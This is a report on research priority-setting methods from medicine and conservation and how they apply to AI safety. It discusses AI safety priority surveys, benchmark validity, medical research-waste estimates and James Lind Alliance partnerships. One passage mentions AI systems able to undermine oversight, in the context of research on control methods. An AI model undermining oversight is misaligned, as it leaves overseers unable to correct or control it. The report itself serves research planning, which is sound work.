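# Research priority-setting methods from health, conservation and other sciences applied to AI safety

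## What research priority setting is and how AI safety does it now

Research priority setting is a structured process for deciding which research questions to work on or fund first. Governments, medical charities and conservation bodies use it when a field has more open questions than its money and researchers can cover. It usually produces a short public list, often a top ten, with an account of who chose the items and how.

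Even without a structured process, grant committees and laboratory heads pick research topics every year, generally one application or project at a time. In a structured exercise, a chosen group compares the options side by side, using the same criteria. The World Health Organization's guide for its staff, *A systematic approach for undertaking a research priority-setting exercise* (2020), recommends being open about which questions an exercise rejects as well as which it selects, so that critics can direct their objections at the method and the data.

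AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In *Expert Survey*, produced for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided the technical side of the field alone into 105 areas, from interpreting a model's internal workings to securing the hardware it runs on. They write that the field is short of money and skilled researchers, and that it is uncertain which directions reduce risk most for a given effort. They warn that without a comparison of these areas, funders may follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out less known work that would achieve more.

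### The parts of an exercise

A priority-setting exercise starts with a commissioner, the body that wants the list of priorities. WHO tells its staff to settle first why they need priorities, who the priorities are for, and who will carry out the research. Because WHO often convenes the experts while other organisations pay for the studies, it advises involving funders and policymakers from the beginning.

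The commissioner then needs a list of options. Organisers can draw it from published reviews, or ask the experts or a wider public for suggestions. Nobody can rank a question that is missing from the list. Respondents to the IAPS survey proposed 16 research directions beyond the 105 areas it listed, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign that their list did not cover the whole field.

Criteria are the standards used to compare options. WHO groups them under public health benefit, scientific feasibility and cost, which often conflict. A new vaccine, for example, could bring an enormous benefit but need many years, a lot of money and science that does not yet exist. The choice of criteria also reflects values, since a commissioner that cares only about the total burden of disease will pass over rare conditions, while one that cares about fairness may include them.

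The panel is the group of people whose judgments the exercise collects. Its make-up affects the result, because patients, clinicians and policymakers tend to want different research. WHO favours a broad panel, partly because a mixed group overlooks fewer topics and because people who helped make a list are more likely to act on it. Experts may have a personal or commercial stake in the result, so the organisers need an agreed way to handle conflicts of interest.

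The exercise then needs a rule for combining many judgments into one result. The guide describes two kinds. The panel can talk until it agrees, which tends to make the result more acceptable to those involved, or the organisers can pool individual scores by a formula, which limits the influence of a vocal minority.

The next step is to publish the priorities with an account of who set them and by what method, since potential users want to know both. The commissioner then hopes for uptake, the use of a published priority list by funders or researchers. Uptake can take a long time to show, and WHO suggests that a plan for following the priorities and evaluating their effect may have to cover five to ten years.

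### Four ways to collect judgments

Elicitation means collecting judgments from selected people by a fixed procedure, such as a survey or a workshop. The simplest procedure is the one-round survey, in which each person answers once, independently of the others. It is cheap and reaches many people, but a respondent who misreads a question has no chance to find out.

In the Delphi method, panel members rate the options anonymously, usually over two or three rounds, and may revise their answers after seeing the group's earlier ones. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it in the 1950s as a forecasting technique. The weaknesses WHO lists include the lack of real dialogue between isolated respondents, a tendency for only interested parties to reply, and fatigue, which leaves fewer people in each round.

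The nominal group technique is a facilitated meeting in which people first write down their views alone, then discuss and rank them. Writing alone first keeps the first or most senior speaker from setting the direction. The discussion lets people question one another's reasons, which is hard to do by questionnaire, but a meeting can include far fewer people.

In a written consensus, a few authors draft a text, a larger group comments, and the authors revise it until the contributors broadly accept it. The text can include reasons and qualifications that a numerical score would leave out. Readers cannot see how many contributors favoured a given item, or how strongly, unless the group also votes.

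### How four AI safety exercises worked

AI safety has recently tried versions of all four. The IAPS survey covered technical research, as does the Singapore Consensus, an agenda that grew out of an international conference. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) wrote the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of the revision, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by RAND, the security company Irregular and others, covers practical and policy work as well as research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), differs from the other three because it ranks risks, and a funder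 cannot tell from such a ranking which research would reduce them.

| Exercise | Form | What people judged | Who took part | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | One-round survey | 105 research areas | 53 of 515 invited researchers | Ranking by promise score |
| Tegmark and colleagues | Written consensus | A draft research agenda | More than 100 participants, 11 countries | Unranked agenda |
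| Casper and Mindermann | Written consensus | A revised agenda | More than 100 contributors, 13 countries | Agenda with three "critical" priorities |
| Saeri and colleagues | Delphi method, three rounds | 24 risks | 272 experts, 37 countries | Risks ordered by expected severity |
| Gekker and colleagues | Interviews, workshop, effort scoring | 68 projects | 5 interviewees, 14 workshop members, 7 effort raters | Two top-ten lists, merged into 18 areas |

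O'Brien and colleagues drew their survey's list of research areas mainly from recent literature and revised it after talking with about 15 experts. They invited researchers who had written exemplary publications in each area, and about one in ten responded, between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew and could skip any area within them. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

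An area's promise score is its mean importance rating multiplied by its mean tractability rating, so the maximum is 25. Multiplying favours areas with balanced ratings. An area with 4 on both criteria scores 16, while one with 5 and 3 scores 15, although both pairs add up to 8. The wording of the second proposition also matters. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, received 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and a funder with $100 million or a ten-year horizon might reasonably rate its tractability higher. People rated only the areas they had picked, so there were few ratings per area. Twenty-nine areas were left out of the ranking because they had too few answers, and the top-ranked area, forecasting new capabilities as models grow, had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

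The Singapore text was written through consultation, without such arithmetic. In 2025 a planning committee of eight compiled a draft from proposals in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and in other research agendas. All conference participants could comment in writing and in person, and Tegmark and colleagues revised the draft over several rounds to capture points of broad agreement. They sorted research into risk assessment, developing trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. O'Brien and colleagues note that the text does not rank directions against each other.

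The July 2026 edition was produced in much the same way, with a steering committee of 14 and a two-day meeting in May. It adds a fourth group of topics, on how society can withstand misuse and failures. Casper and Mindermann also come closer to ranking by calling three priorities critical in view of the past year's events: work against growing misuse such as cyberattacks, safety for powerful models that anyone can download, and testing and control methods that still work on systems able to undermine oversight. They do not rank the three. The description of the process covers drafts, comments and revisions but no vote or scoring, so it is unclear how many contributors would have picked the same three.

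Saeri and colleagues used a more elaborate method to rate their 24 risks, which come from an earlier MIT classification that condensed 1,725 documented risks from 74 frameworks. According to MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included professors, government policymakers, staff of national AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. For each risk in their field, panel members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could change their ratings. This was meant to remove disagreements caused only by misunderstood definitions and leave the real ones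 visible.

Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Everyone could also name three top concerns from the whole list, which produced a different order from the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. The two questions went to different sets of people and involved different kinds of judgment, so neither order is simply the correct one.

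The larger limit for research planning, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not ask which countermeasures work or how tractable each risk is. Tractability matters because a grave risk with no promising line of research may deserve less research funding than a moderate risk with an obvious next experiment. MIT nevertheless presents some of the panel's comments as views on tractability, so someone who reads only the summary could mistake the study for a guide to where effort would be effective.

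Gekker and colleagues did try to estimate that pay-off. Five interviews, from 30 invitations, helped to produce a first list of 60 projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met, proposed additions, rated each project's importance alone and afterwards discussed their reasons in small groups. This comes close to the nominal group technique, except that a formula produced the final order. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts of a serious scale. The formula was:

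cost-effectiveness = mean importance ÷ (mean effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project, which on this reckoning shares the value equally with those already under way.

Before averaging, the team converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the raters had seen. If one of the fourteen raters changes a rating from 4 to 5, this adds 90 points to the total and raises the mean by about 6.4, which is more than the 5.9-point gap between first and fifth place on the importance list.

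The rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness differ sharply. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets came first for importance, with 46.89, but scored 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security resources came first for cost-effectiveness, with 2.29, despite an importance score of only 8.75. Among the projects near the top of either ranking, importance varies about fivefold, while the denominator of the cost-effectiveness score, calculated from the published scores, varies several hundredfold. Gekker and colleagues report that the counts of existing efforts had the least influence of the three inputs, so the seven people who rated effort probably shaped the cost-effectiveness ranking more than the fourteen people at the workshop did. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the cost-effective items are mostly shared groundwork,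 while many of the most important ones are among the hardest to carry out.

All these exercises date from 2025 or 2026, so little is known yet about their uptake. Health research has a longer but mixed record. A review of WHO's work from 2002 to 2018 found 115 documents containing more than 2,000 priorities. As WHO admits, few of the exercises used a clear method, there was no standard way to publish the results, and hardly anyone checked whether an exercise had made a difference. Medicine, global health and conservation science have since had time to build stricter procedures and test some of them. This report examines what the people who run AI safety's exercises could learn from these fields.

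## How medicine came to count wasted research

Medicine's interest in priority setting comes partly from evidence that much of its research helps nobody. Chalmers and Glasziou (2009) gathered this evidence in *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*, published in The Lancet, and estimated that correctable problems waste more than 85% of the money invested in medical research. Research waste here means spending on studies that cannot inform anyone because they address the wrong question, are badly designed, are never published or are reported too poorly to use.

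The article opens with a medical researcher who had myeloma, a blood cancer. Investigators had presented early findings from four relevant trials at meetings, but years later they still had not published the full results, so the researcher had to choose a treatment without them.

### Four places where research goes to waste

A study can fail because of the question it asks. Public research funding follows the burden of disease only loosely, and patients often want different studies from the ones researchers run. Hardly anyone had measured how much research is wasted this way, and Chalmers and Glasziou gave no overall percentage. In one analysis they cite, only nine of 334 studies compared what researchers wanted to investigate with what patients or clinicians wanted.

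A study can also repeat earlier work or have a design that cannot give a reliable answer. A team planning a new trial ought to start from a systematic review, which gathers and assesses all the research on a question by a stated method. Yet only 11 of the 24 trial authors who answered a survey knew of the relevant reviews when they designed their studies. Design flaws were also common. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which treatment each patient receives. The staff who enrol patients should not know which treatment comes next, or they could steer healthier patients towards the one they favour. Among 234 trials in leading medical journals, 18% had inadequate safeguards against this and another 26% unclear ones.

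Many finished studies then go unpublished. A review of 79 follow-up studies found that only 53% of the research presented in meeting abstracts had been published in full after nine years. Disappointing results were less likely to be published, mainly because sponsors and researchers held them back, not because journal editors rejected them.

Published reports can still be unusable. A doctor cannot copy a smoking-cessation programme, for example, if the report does not describe the advice given. Only about 60% of trial reports described the treatment adequately. Much of this loss can be repaired after publication, since checking references and contacting the authors could raise the figure to 90%.

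### The arithmetic behind the 85%

The estimate counts three of these four losses. Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), in *Is 85% of health research really "wasted"?*, worked through it for 100 research projects:

1. Researchers never publish about half of the projects, which leaves 50.
2. About half of the published reports are too unclear or incomplete to use, which leaves 25.
3. About half of those studies have serious, avoidable design flaws, which leaves 12.5.

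share wasted = 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875

The 85% estimate of wasted research is 87.5% rounded down. It leaves out waste from the choice of question and from inefficient regulation, because a justifiable estimate for either was hard to reach. The figure would therefore be the same if every study addressed a question that patients cared about, so it is a misreading to cite it as the gain available from better priority setting.

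The three halves are rough, and the text of the 2009 article gives slightly smaller losses: 44% for design (counting unclear cases as failures), 47% for publication and 40% for reporting. Together, these losses compound to 82% waste. If only the 18% of trials with clearly inadequate safeguards count as badly designed, waste falls to 74%.

Multiplication also assumes that the losses are independent, so a badly designed study is no more likely than a good one to have a bad report. If the losses tend to fall on the same studies, more studies escape them all. Glasziou and Chalmers reply that the reporting figures come from published studies only, so they already allow for non-publication, and that the link between design and publication appears modest.

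Three later studies allow a direct check because each assessed all three losses in the same trials. *Research waste in surgical randomized controlled trials* (Chapman, Aldaffaa and colleagues, 2019) covers surgery, *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers treatments that act on the immune system, and *Profiles of research waste in randomized clinical trials* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers breast cancer. All three studies counted a trial as wasted if at least one of the three losses applied to it. In the table, the percentages for reporting and design refer to the published trials that the teams could read, and the second-to-last column multiplies the three rates as Glasziou and Chalmers did.

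| Study | Trials | Published | Adequate report | No design flaw | Waste by multiplication | Waste counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and colleagues | 304 | 73% | 44% | 27% | 91% | 85% |
| Li and colleagues | 164 | 45% | 84% | 50% | 81% | 77% |
| Tang and colleagues | 240 | 78% | 80% | 84% | 48% | 47% |

Multiplication overstates the waste each time, but by six percentage points at most. The definition of a fault affects the estimate far more. Chapman and colleagues set the pass mark for reporting at the median of their own sample, so roughly half the trials were bound to fail. They also counted an unclear risk of bias, or the lack of a cited systematic review, as a design flaw, while Tang and colleagues counted neither. The exact match between the surgical result and the well-known 85% estimate is therefore partly a coincidence.

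Another weakness is that the estimate treats unpublished work as a total loss. The team that ran a study may still learn from it, and its results can come out in other ways. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that, after more than five years, 72% of trials completed between 2014 and 2017 had been published, but 84% had results available in some form.

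Glasziou and Chalmers answer that results nobody else can see add nothing to shared knowledge, but they agree that much of the loss is recoverable. They suggest that publishing the unpublished studies and fixing poor reports might recover up to 75% of the waste. This looks too high on their own assumptions. Non-publication and poor reporting account for 75 of the 100 projects, but half of those 75 would also have design flaws. Fixing the publication and reporting problems would therefore recover 37.5 sound studies, or 43% of the waste.

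The conversion into money is the least secure step. Glasziou and Chalmers applied the 85% to worldwide spending of $200 billion a year and arrived at $170 billion. But the 85% is a share of studies, not of spending, and Li and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both found less waste among larger trials, which usually cost more. The evidence also comes mainly from clinical trials, while the 2009 article reported that over two-thirds of British government and charity funding went to basic research. Glasziou and Chalmers believe that laboratory research preceding human trials has problems at least as great, but the 85% does not measure them.

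### Whether waste has fallen

The Lancet returned to the subject in 2014 with a series of five papers that made 17 recommendations. In the opening comment, Macleod, Michie and colleagues (2014) added burdensome and inconsistent regulation to the sources of waste. They traced much of the problem to incentives. Universities and funders reward grants won and papers in prestigious journals, so a researcher whose idea fails gains more by moving on than by writing up the failure.

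Trial methods have improved over the long run. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* (Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues, 2021) used a machine-learning tool to estimate the risk of bias in papers published since 1966. Between the early 1990s and 2010–2018, the risk from poor randomisation fell from 54% to 36%, and the risk from staff foreseeing the next patient's treatment fell from 63% to 51%. The share of papers giving a registration number, which shows that the trial is on a public register, rose from under 1% to 47%. But the risk from patients and staff knowing who received which treatment has increased since 2000. The tool matched human judgments only 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of bias. The comparison begins long before 2009, so it cannot show what the campaign against waste contributed.

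The remaining problem is large. In *Tolerating bad health research*, Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues (2022) examined 1,640 trials from recent systematic reviews and found that 62% had a high risk of bias and only 8% had a low one. They conclude that 88% of trial spending is wasted, but 88% is the share of participants who were in trials with a high or unclear risk of bias. Counting every unclear case as waste is harsh, and because recent reviews include old trials, the result is weak evidence of how the problem has changed over time.

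Researchers also continue to neglect earlier work. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* combines checks from 12 medical disciplines. On average, fewer than half of new clinical studies used a systematic review to justify the work, and the share ranged from 16% to 87%. Glasziou and Chalmers wrote in *Research waste is still a scandal* (2018) that there had been progress but there was still a long way to go.

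### Research without a present user

The demand that research answer its users' questions suits some kinds of research better than others, as Frances Rawle of the UK's Medical Research Council, a public funder, argued in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2017). Rawle accepted that patients may well have different priorities from researchers, but said this is no evidence that grant committees without lay members fund pointless science. In specialised basic research, Rawle said, it is hard to find even other scientists who feel qualified to judge a proposal.

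Ioannidis (2016) severely criticizes clinical studies in *Why Most Clinical Research Is Not Useful*, but accepts that practical impact is a poor test for "blue-sky" research. One reason is that basic findings take longer to reach patients. This may partly explain the gap in health benefits in *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*, which compares the effects of 29 research grants. Clinical projects had an average rating of 4.0 for health benefits, against 1.9 for basic projects. Basic projects rated higher on producing knowledge, with 5.4 against 4.4.

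*How to increase value and reduce waste when research priorities are set* (Chalmers, Bracken and colleagues, 2014), part of the 2014 series, partly answers the objection. It does not count a disappointing result as waste if the funder chose the idea openly and for good reasons. Funders are then judged on their choice, which they can defend at the time, rather than on the outcome. The objection also does not affect the 85% estimate, which excludes waste from the choice of question. Exploratory studies, like any others, are no use to other scientists who cannot read them or trust their methods. Much AI safety research, including work on models' internal workings, is exploratory in this sense. A panel could reasonably judge it by what other researchers would learn from it, and still expect sound methods and full publication.

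### Signs of waste in AI safety research

AI safety has no equivalent of the 85% estimate, but there is evidence on some of the same faults. The closest counterpart to a badly designed trial is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule) that does not measure what it is named for. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that benchmark scores influence safety checks before release and guidelines for buying AI systems, yet researchers rarely audit what the scores measure.

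*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews about 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38% explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 68%, the test consisted of single exchanges with a model, a poor match for the long conversations and multi-step tasks in which a system may cause harm.

One way to check a benchmark is to compare its scores with those from other tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether 56 benchmarks agree with tests of the same quality and whether they agree too closely with tests of different qualities. Many safety benchmarks have trouble with the second check. Ren and colleagues, cited in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), found that scores on many of them correlate strongly with general capability. A company could appear to make progress on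 safety just by training a more capable model.

Language-model benchmarks in general have similar faults. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of them, and more than half had a disputed definition of what they measured or no definition, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. This is indirect evidence about safety research, because most of these benchmarks test other abilities.

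It is less clear whether AI safety studies build on earlier ones. Results from benchmarks that each define harm in their own way are hard to combine, so the 38% figure is a bad sign. But it does not measure how many teams looked for previous work before they started, which is closer to what medical researchers track when they count cited reviews.

The share of null results (results that show no effect) that go unpublished is unknown. Chapman and colleagues counted unpublished surgical trials by searching for a paper to match each trial's entry in a public register. AI safety has no comparable register of planned experiments, so people outside a team may never learn that a failed experiment took place.

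Internal evaluations by AI companies are partly visible to outsiders. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations. However, outsiders cannot reproduce the safety claims, because key parts of the risk assessment remain redacted and the capability tests rely heavily on internal methods. The paper also notes that Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents to make the test repeatable. Such reproducibility is optional, and there is no common standard for it.

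Counting every redacted evaluation as waste would repeat a weakness of the medical estimate. A company can still act on what it learned, and some details, such as how a model helped with a cyberattack, could be dangerous to publish. But outside researchers and funders may spend time and money on work that the company has already done.

### What better priorities can repair

Priority setting mainly affects which questions researchers study. It can also reduce duplication if the organisers map existing studies before ranking new ones. *Assessment of research waste part 1* examines 39 trials of vitamin D supplements for bone health published at least five years after the evidence had reached a tipping point. Fourteen were not novel, and another 13 added no new clinical knowledge. Such trials can be well designed, published and clearly reported, so the 85% calculation would not count this waste.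 A panel that knew the earlier results could have advised against them.

A priority list does little about careless methods, unpublished results or unclear reports, but funders can address these through grant conditions. A programme of the UK's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) routinely requires or commissions a systematic review before it funds a new study. *The INVEST project* reports that 77% of the trials the programme funded between 2006 and 2008 cited a review in the application, rising to 100% of those funded in 2013. The rule changed what applicants submitted or which applications succeeded, though a citation does not prove that the review shaped the design. Pirosca and colleagues also want funders to refuse any trial whose team lacks a statistician and a methodologist. An AI safety funder could ask grantees to register their experiments, publish null results and release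 test materials where this is safe.

Because the losses multiply, fixing one makes fixing the others more valuable. If only half of all studies addressed a question worth answering, 6.25 of the 100 projects in the original calculation would be both worthwhile and usable. Perfect priority setting or full publication alone would double that to 12.5, and the two together would raise it to 25.

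## James Lind Alliance partnerships

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative that began in 2004, works to reduce research on the wrong questions, a kind of waste that the 85% estimate leaves out. It brings patients, carers and clinicians together in priority setting partnerships (PSPs), each of which agrees on a list of top research questions for one condition or area of care. The first partnership, on asthma, finished in 2007. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, the Alliance has supported more than 200 partnerships.

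### From open questions to a top ten

The James Lind Alliance (2021) describes its method in a guidebook, now in its tenth version. A partnership usually takes 12 to 18 months to agree on its priorities. A steering group of around 12 patients, carers and clinicians meets monthly and decides the scope. An adviser trained by the Alliance chairs the group as a neutral facilitator. A coordinator and an information specialist do much of the work. The coordinator works at least one or two days a week, and the information specialist spends 20 to 30 days sorting and checking questions.

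The first survey gathers "uncertainties", the Alliance's word for unanswered questions. Patients describe what worries or puzzles them, and clinicians recall moments in a consultation when they did not know what to do. The survey avoids asking for research questions because most respondents have never written one. It typically stays open for two to three months, and the Alliance sets no target for responses. A partnership on life after stroke received 548 questions from 106 people, while one on bipolar disorder received 14,398 from 3,285 people.

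The information specialist removes out-of-scope submissions and merges similar ones into summary questions. Ideally each summary question names a group of patients, a treatment, an alternative to compare it with and an outcome, but the last two are often missing from what people send. The steering group checks that the new wording keeps the original meaning. A public spreadsheet links each summary question to the submissions behind it.

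The partnership then checks that research has not already answered the questions. A question passes if no up-to-date, reliable systematic review addresses it, or if such a review shows that the uncertainty remains. The Alliance counts a review as up to date if it is less than three years old. At a minimum, the specialist should search the main British clinical guidelines and the Cochrane Database, a large collection of systematic reviews. The partnership must publish a form explaining how it searched. It removes answered questions from the list, but they are still useful because they show that an answer has not reached the people who need it. The dementia partnership passed its answered questions to the communications team of the Alzheimer's Society, a charity.

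A second survey cuts the list from at most 60 or 70 questions to about 25. The Alliance prefers to have people choose their top ten, because ratings on a scale tend to produce very small differences between questions. Organisers rank the questions separately for patients and carers and for clinicians, then combine the two rankings, so the larger group cannot outvote the smaller one. O'Connor, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Research priorities for faecal incontinence in adults*, simply added the ranks:

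combined rank = rank among patients and carers + rank among professionals

A lower total means a higher priority. Controlling sudden bowel urgency ranked 1st among patients and carers and 19th among professionals, while nerve stimulation treatments ranked 19th and 1st respectively. Both questions therefore scored 20, and both went through to the final stage.

Between 12 and 30 patients, carers and clinicians choose the top ten questions at a one-day workshop, using an adapted nominal group technique. Participants first rank the questions at home. In small groups, they explain their top and bottom choices and then rank the whole list together. The facilitators combine the groups' rankings, mix up the groups and repeat the exercise. Finally, all the participants settle the top ten together, by a vote if discussion fails. The Alliance accepts that different people on a different day could produce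 a different list.

### A partnership on end-of-life care

*Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a partnership that updated a 2015 list of research priorities. The partnership ran from May 2023 to February 2025, which is longer than usual. Its steering group had six patient and carer representatives, nine professionals and six observers from research funders.

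The first survey drew 1,046 responses. The team excluded seven blank ones and seven from people who identified only as researchers. The other 1,032 contained 2,052 uncertainties, and the team removed 418 of these. A subgroup that included people with lived experience then refined the remaining 1,634 into 79 questions over 12 hours of online meetings. The team found 292 relevant systematic reviews, which fully answered none of the questions and partly answered only one.

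All 79 questions therefore went into the second survey, which 626 people completed. The survey used a four-point rating scale, contrary to the Alliance's advice, because people who tested both formats preferred it. The team combined the 20 questions ranked highest by people with lived experience and the 20 ranked highest by professionals. The two sets overlapped so much that the shortlist had only 24 questions.

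Eleven professionals, five carers and four bereaved relatives or friends attended the workshop. None of them was living with a life-limiting illness. The group ranked care for people with dementia first. Adequate pain relief, which had come first in the survey, came 22nd.

Hudson and colleagues report this drop but do not explain it. The discussion may have changed people's minds, or the 20 participants may already have held different views from the 626 respondents. The survey scores may also have been close together, which the Alliance warns can happen with rating scales. A separate group of 20 people with lived experience, which advised the project throughout, persuaded the partnership to promote all 24 priorities instead of the usual ten, partly so that pain relief would still get attention.

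### Why most researchers cannot vote

Researchers who are not also patients, carers or practising clinicians cannot vote on a partnership's priorities, and neither can representatives of drug companies or other businesses. The James Lind Alliance excludes these groups because others might think they have a vested interest in the result, and because they already have other ways to influence what gets studied. This rule is based on a person's role, whereas clinical guideline panels, discussed later, consider each person's financial and intellectual interests.

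Researchers can still sit on the steering group, observe the workshop and later turn the broad priorities into studies. Someone who works only as a researcher cannot vote, even if they lead the partnership, but clinicians who also do research may vote if they treat patients and declare their interests.

A partnership on pressure ulcers, wounds that people can develop when they cannot move, had to apply these rules in a field with close ties to industry. *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership* (Madden and Morley, 2016) reports that several makers of wound-care devices offered money or other support, and the partnership accepted none of it. Some steering group members with no personal or current clinical experience of pressure ulcers joined the discussions but abstained from voting.

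Researchers who had no say in the list may be less interested in it. *Learning from JLA Evaluations* (Crowe, 2015) reports that one participant at a 2015 meeting suggested that involving non-clinical researchers might help partnerships get their priorities studied.

### The evidence that researchers and patients want different things

The case for the voting rule rests partly on comparisons between what researchers study and what patients and clinicians want. Tallon and colleagues published an early comparison in 2000, on osteoarthritis of the knee. The vast majority of published treatment studies concerned drugs, but patients, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners had little enthusiasm for drug trials. They wanted more rigorous tests of physiotherapy and surgery, and better evidence on education and ways of coping. This finding helped prompt the creation of the Alliance.

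In *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) looked for the same pattern across many conditions. They listed the treatments mentioned in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, which finished between 2007 and 2013. They also drew random samples of trials registered between 2003 and 2012 that recruited patients in the UK. The table shows shares of all the treatments mentioned in each group.

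| Type of treatment | Partnership priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological medicines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 30% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, care services, diet, mixed and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Non-drug treatments made up 82% of the treatments in partnership priorities, 63% of those in non-commercial trials and 14% of those in commercial trials. The non-commercial figure is more informative than the commercial one, because drug companies can be expected to run few trials of non-drug treatments such as exercise classes.

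The classification probably exaggerates the gap. Crowe and colleagues put priorities that named no specific treatment under "other", which is part of the last row. One of their examples asks which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, and the answer might well be a drug. The trial register may also miss non-drug research that doesn't use trials. But the gap in drug research between partnerships and commercial trials is too large to close by reclassifying a few priorities. Crowe had co-chaired the Alliance and another author was its senior adviser, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

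A mismatch does not prove that researchers are choosing badly. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are often easier to design and interpret than trials of therapy or services, which a funder can reasonably consider. But some questions may never occur to researchers. The asthma partnership found strong interest in breathing exercises, and a funder later paid for a randomised trial of them. Staley, Crowe and colleagues found that few studies had examined what usually happens to priorities after a partnership sets them.

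### Criticisms and replies

The people who take part are not typical of those affected. Women made up about 80% of respondents to the first survey in both the end-of-life and the faecal incontinence partnerships, and nearly 90% of respondents were white. Some of the imbalance is expected, since faecal incontinence is more common in women. Illness can also keep people away. Some members of the pressure ulcer steering group joined by video call because travel could make their wounds worse.

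The Alliance replies that it cares more about a balance between patients and clinicians than about how representative each participant is. It also encourages partnerships to seek out missing groups. A Dutch partnership on juvenile arthritis held discussions with children aged 10 to 13, and the children's two favourite questions reached the final top ten. Such efforts work best if they start early, because equal voting later cannot restore questions that have already been excluded. Crowe reports that two Oxford researchers, Rosamund Snow and Joanna Crocker, analysed the type 1 diabetes partnership and found that it was more likely to rule questions out of scope when they came from patients and carers than when they came from professionals.

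A joint list can also hide disagreement. In a partnership on premature birth, parents and other service users were more interested in care before the birth, while clinicians were more interested in care after it. The eczema partnership dealt with this by separating the priorities both groups shared from those that mattered to only one.

Merging questions loses detail. The scoliosis partnership received questions about specific drugs, braces, exercises and night-time shorts for children with cerebral palsy, and combined them into a single question about the best strategies for preventing curvature of the spine. A researcher reading only the summary would not know which treatments people had asked about. The Alliance responds that the list is meant to mark important areas, and that researchers can find the details in the public spreadsheet. But researchers may not look there, and the spreadsheet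 cannot clarify submissions that were vague from the start. The end-of-life partnership received answers as brief as "symptom management", and had to leave some individual symptoms off its list because it could not tell what the question was.

Broad wording also weakens the check for existing answers, because the check can remove only questions narrow enough to have an answer. Hudson and colleagues searched for reviews relevant to all 83 questions from the 2015 exercise and found 464, which partly answered 20 questions and fully answered none. O'Connor and colleagues removed none of their 54 questions either. These results may reflect a lack of research in these fields, but no review could fully answer a question as broad as how to improve end-of-life care in hospital.

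Another objection is that partnerships favour research that can soon be put to practical use. The survey questions are about present experience, and clinicians submit problems directly related to treating patients. Madden and Morley trace this emphasis to the movement for evidence-based health care, from which the Alliance grew, and ask what should happen to questions that do not suit a randomised trial. Many partnerships have since widened their scope to cover prevention, diagnosis and the organisation of care, and some include the causes and likely course of a disease.

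Partnerships still find it harder to accommodate basic science. Steering groups may add research recommendations from published reviews, but some leave out those that are too technical for people outside research. The faecal incontinence partnership shows that lay people can take an interest in biological mechanisms. In its interim vote, a question about signals between the brain and the gut came third and one about gut microbes came fourth. The brain and gut question had a short plain-language explanation beside it. However, professionals ranked both questions higher than patients did, and both had an obvious link to a symptom. A question about a basic process with no known link to any disease would be much less likely to rank highly.

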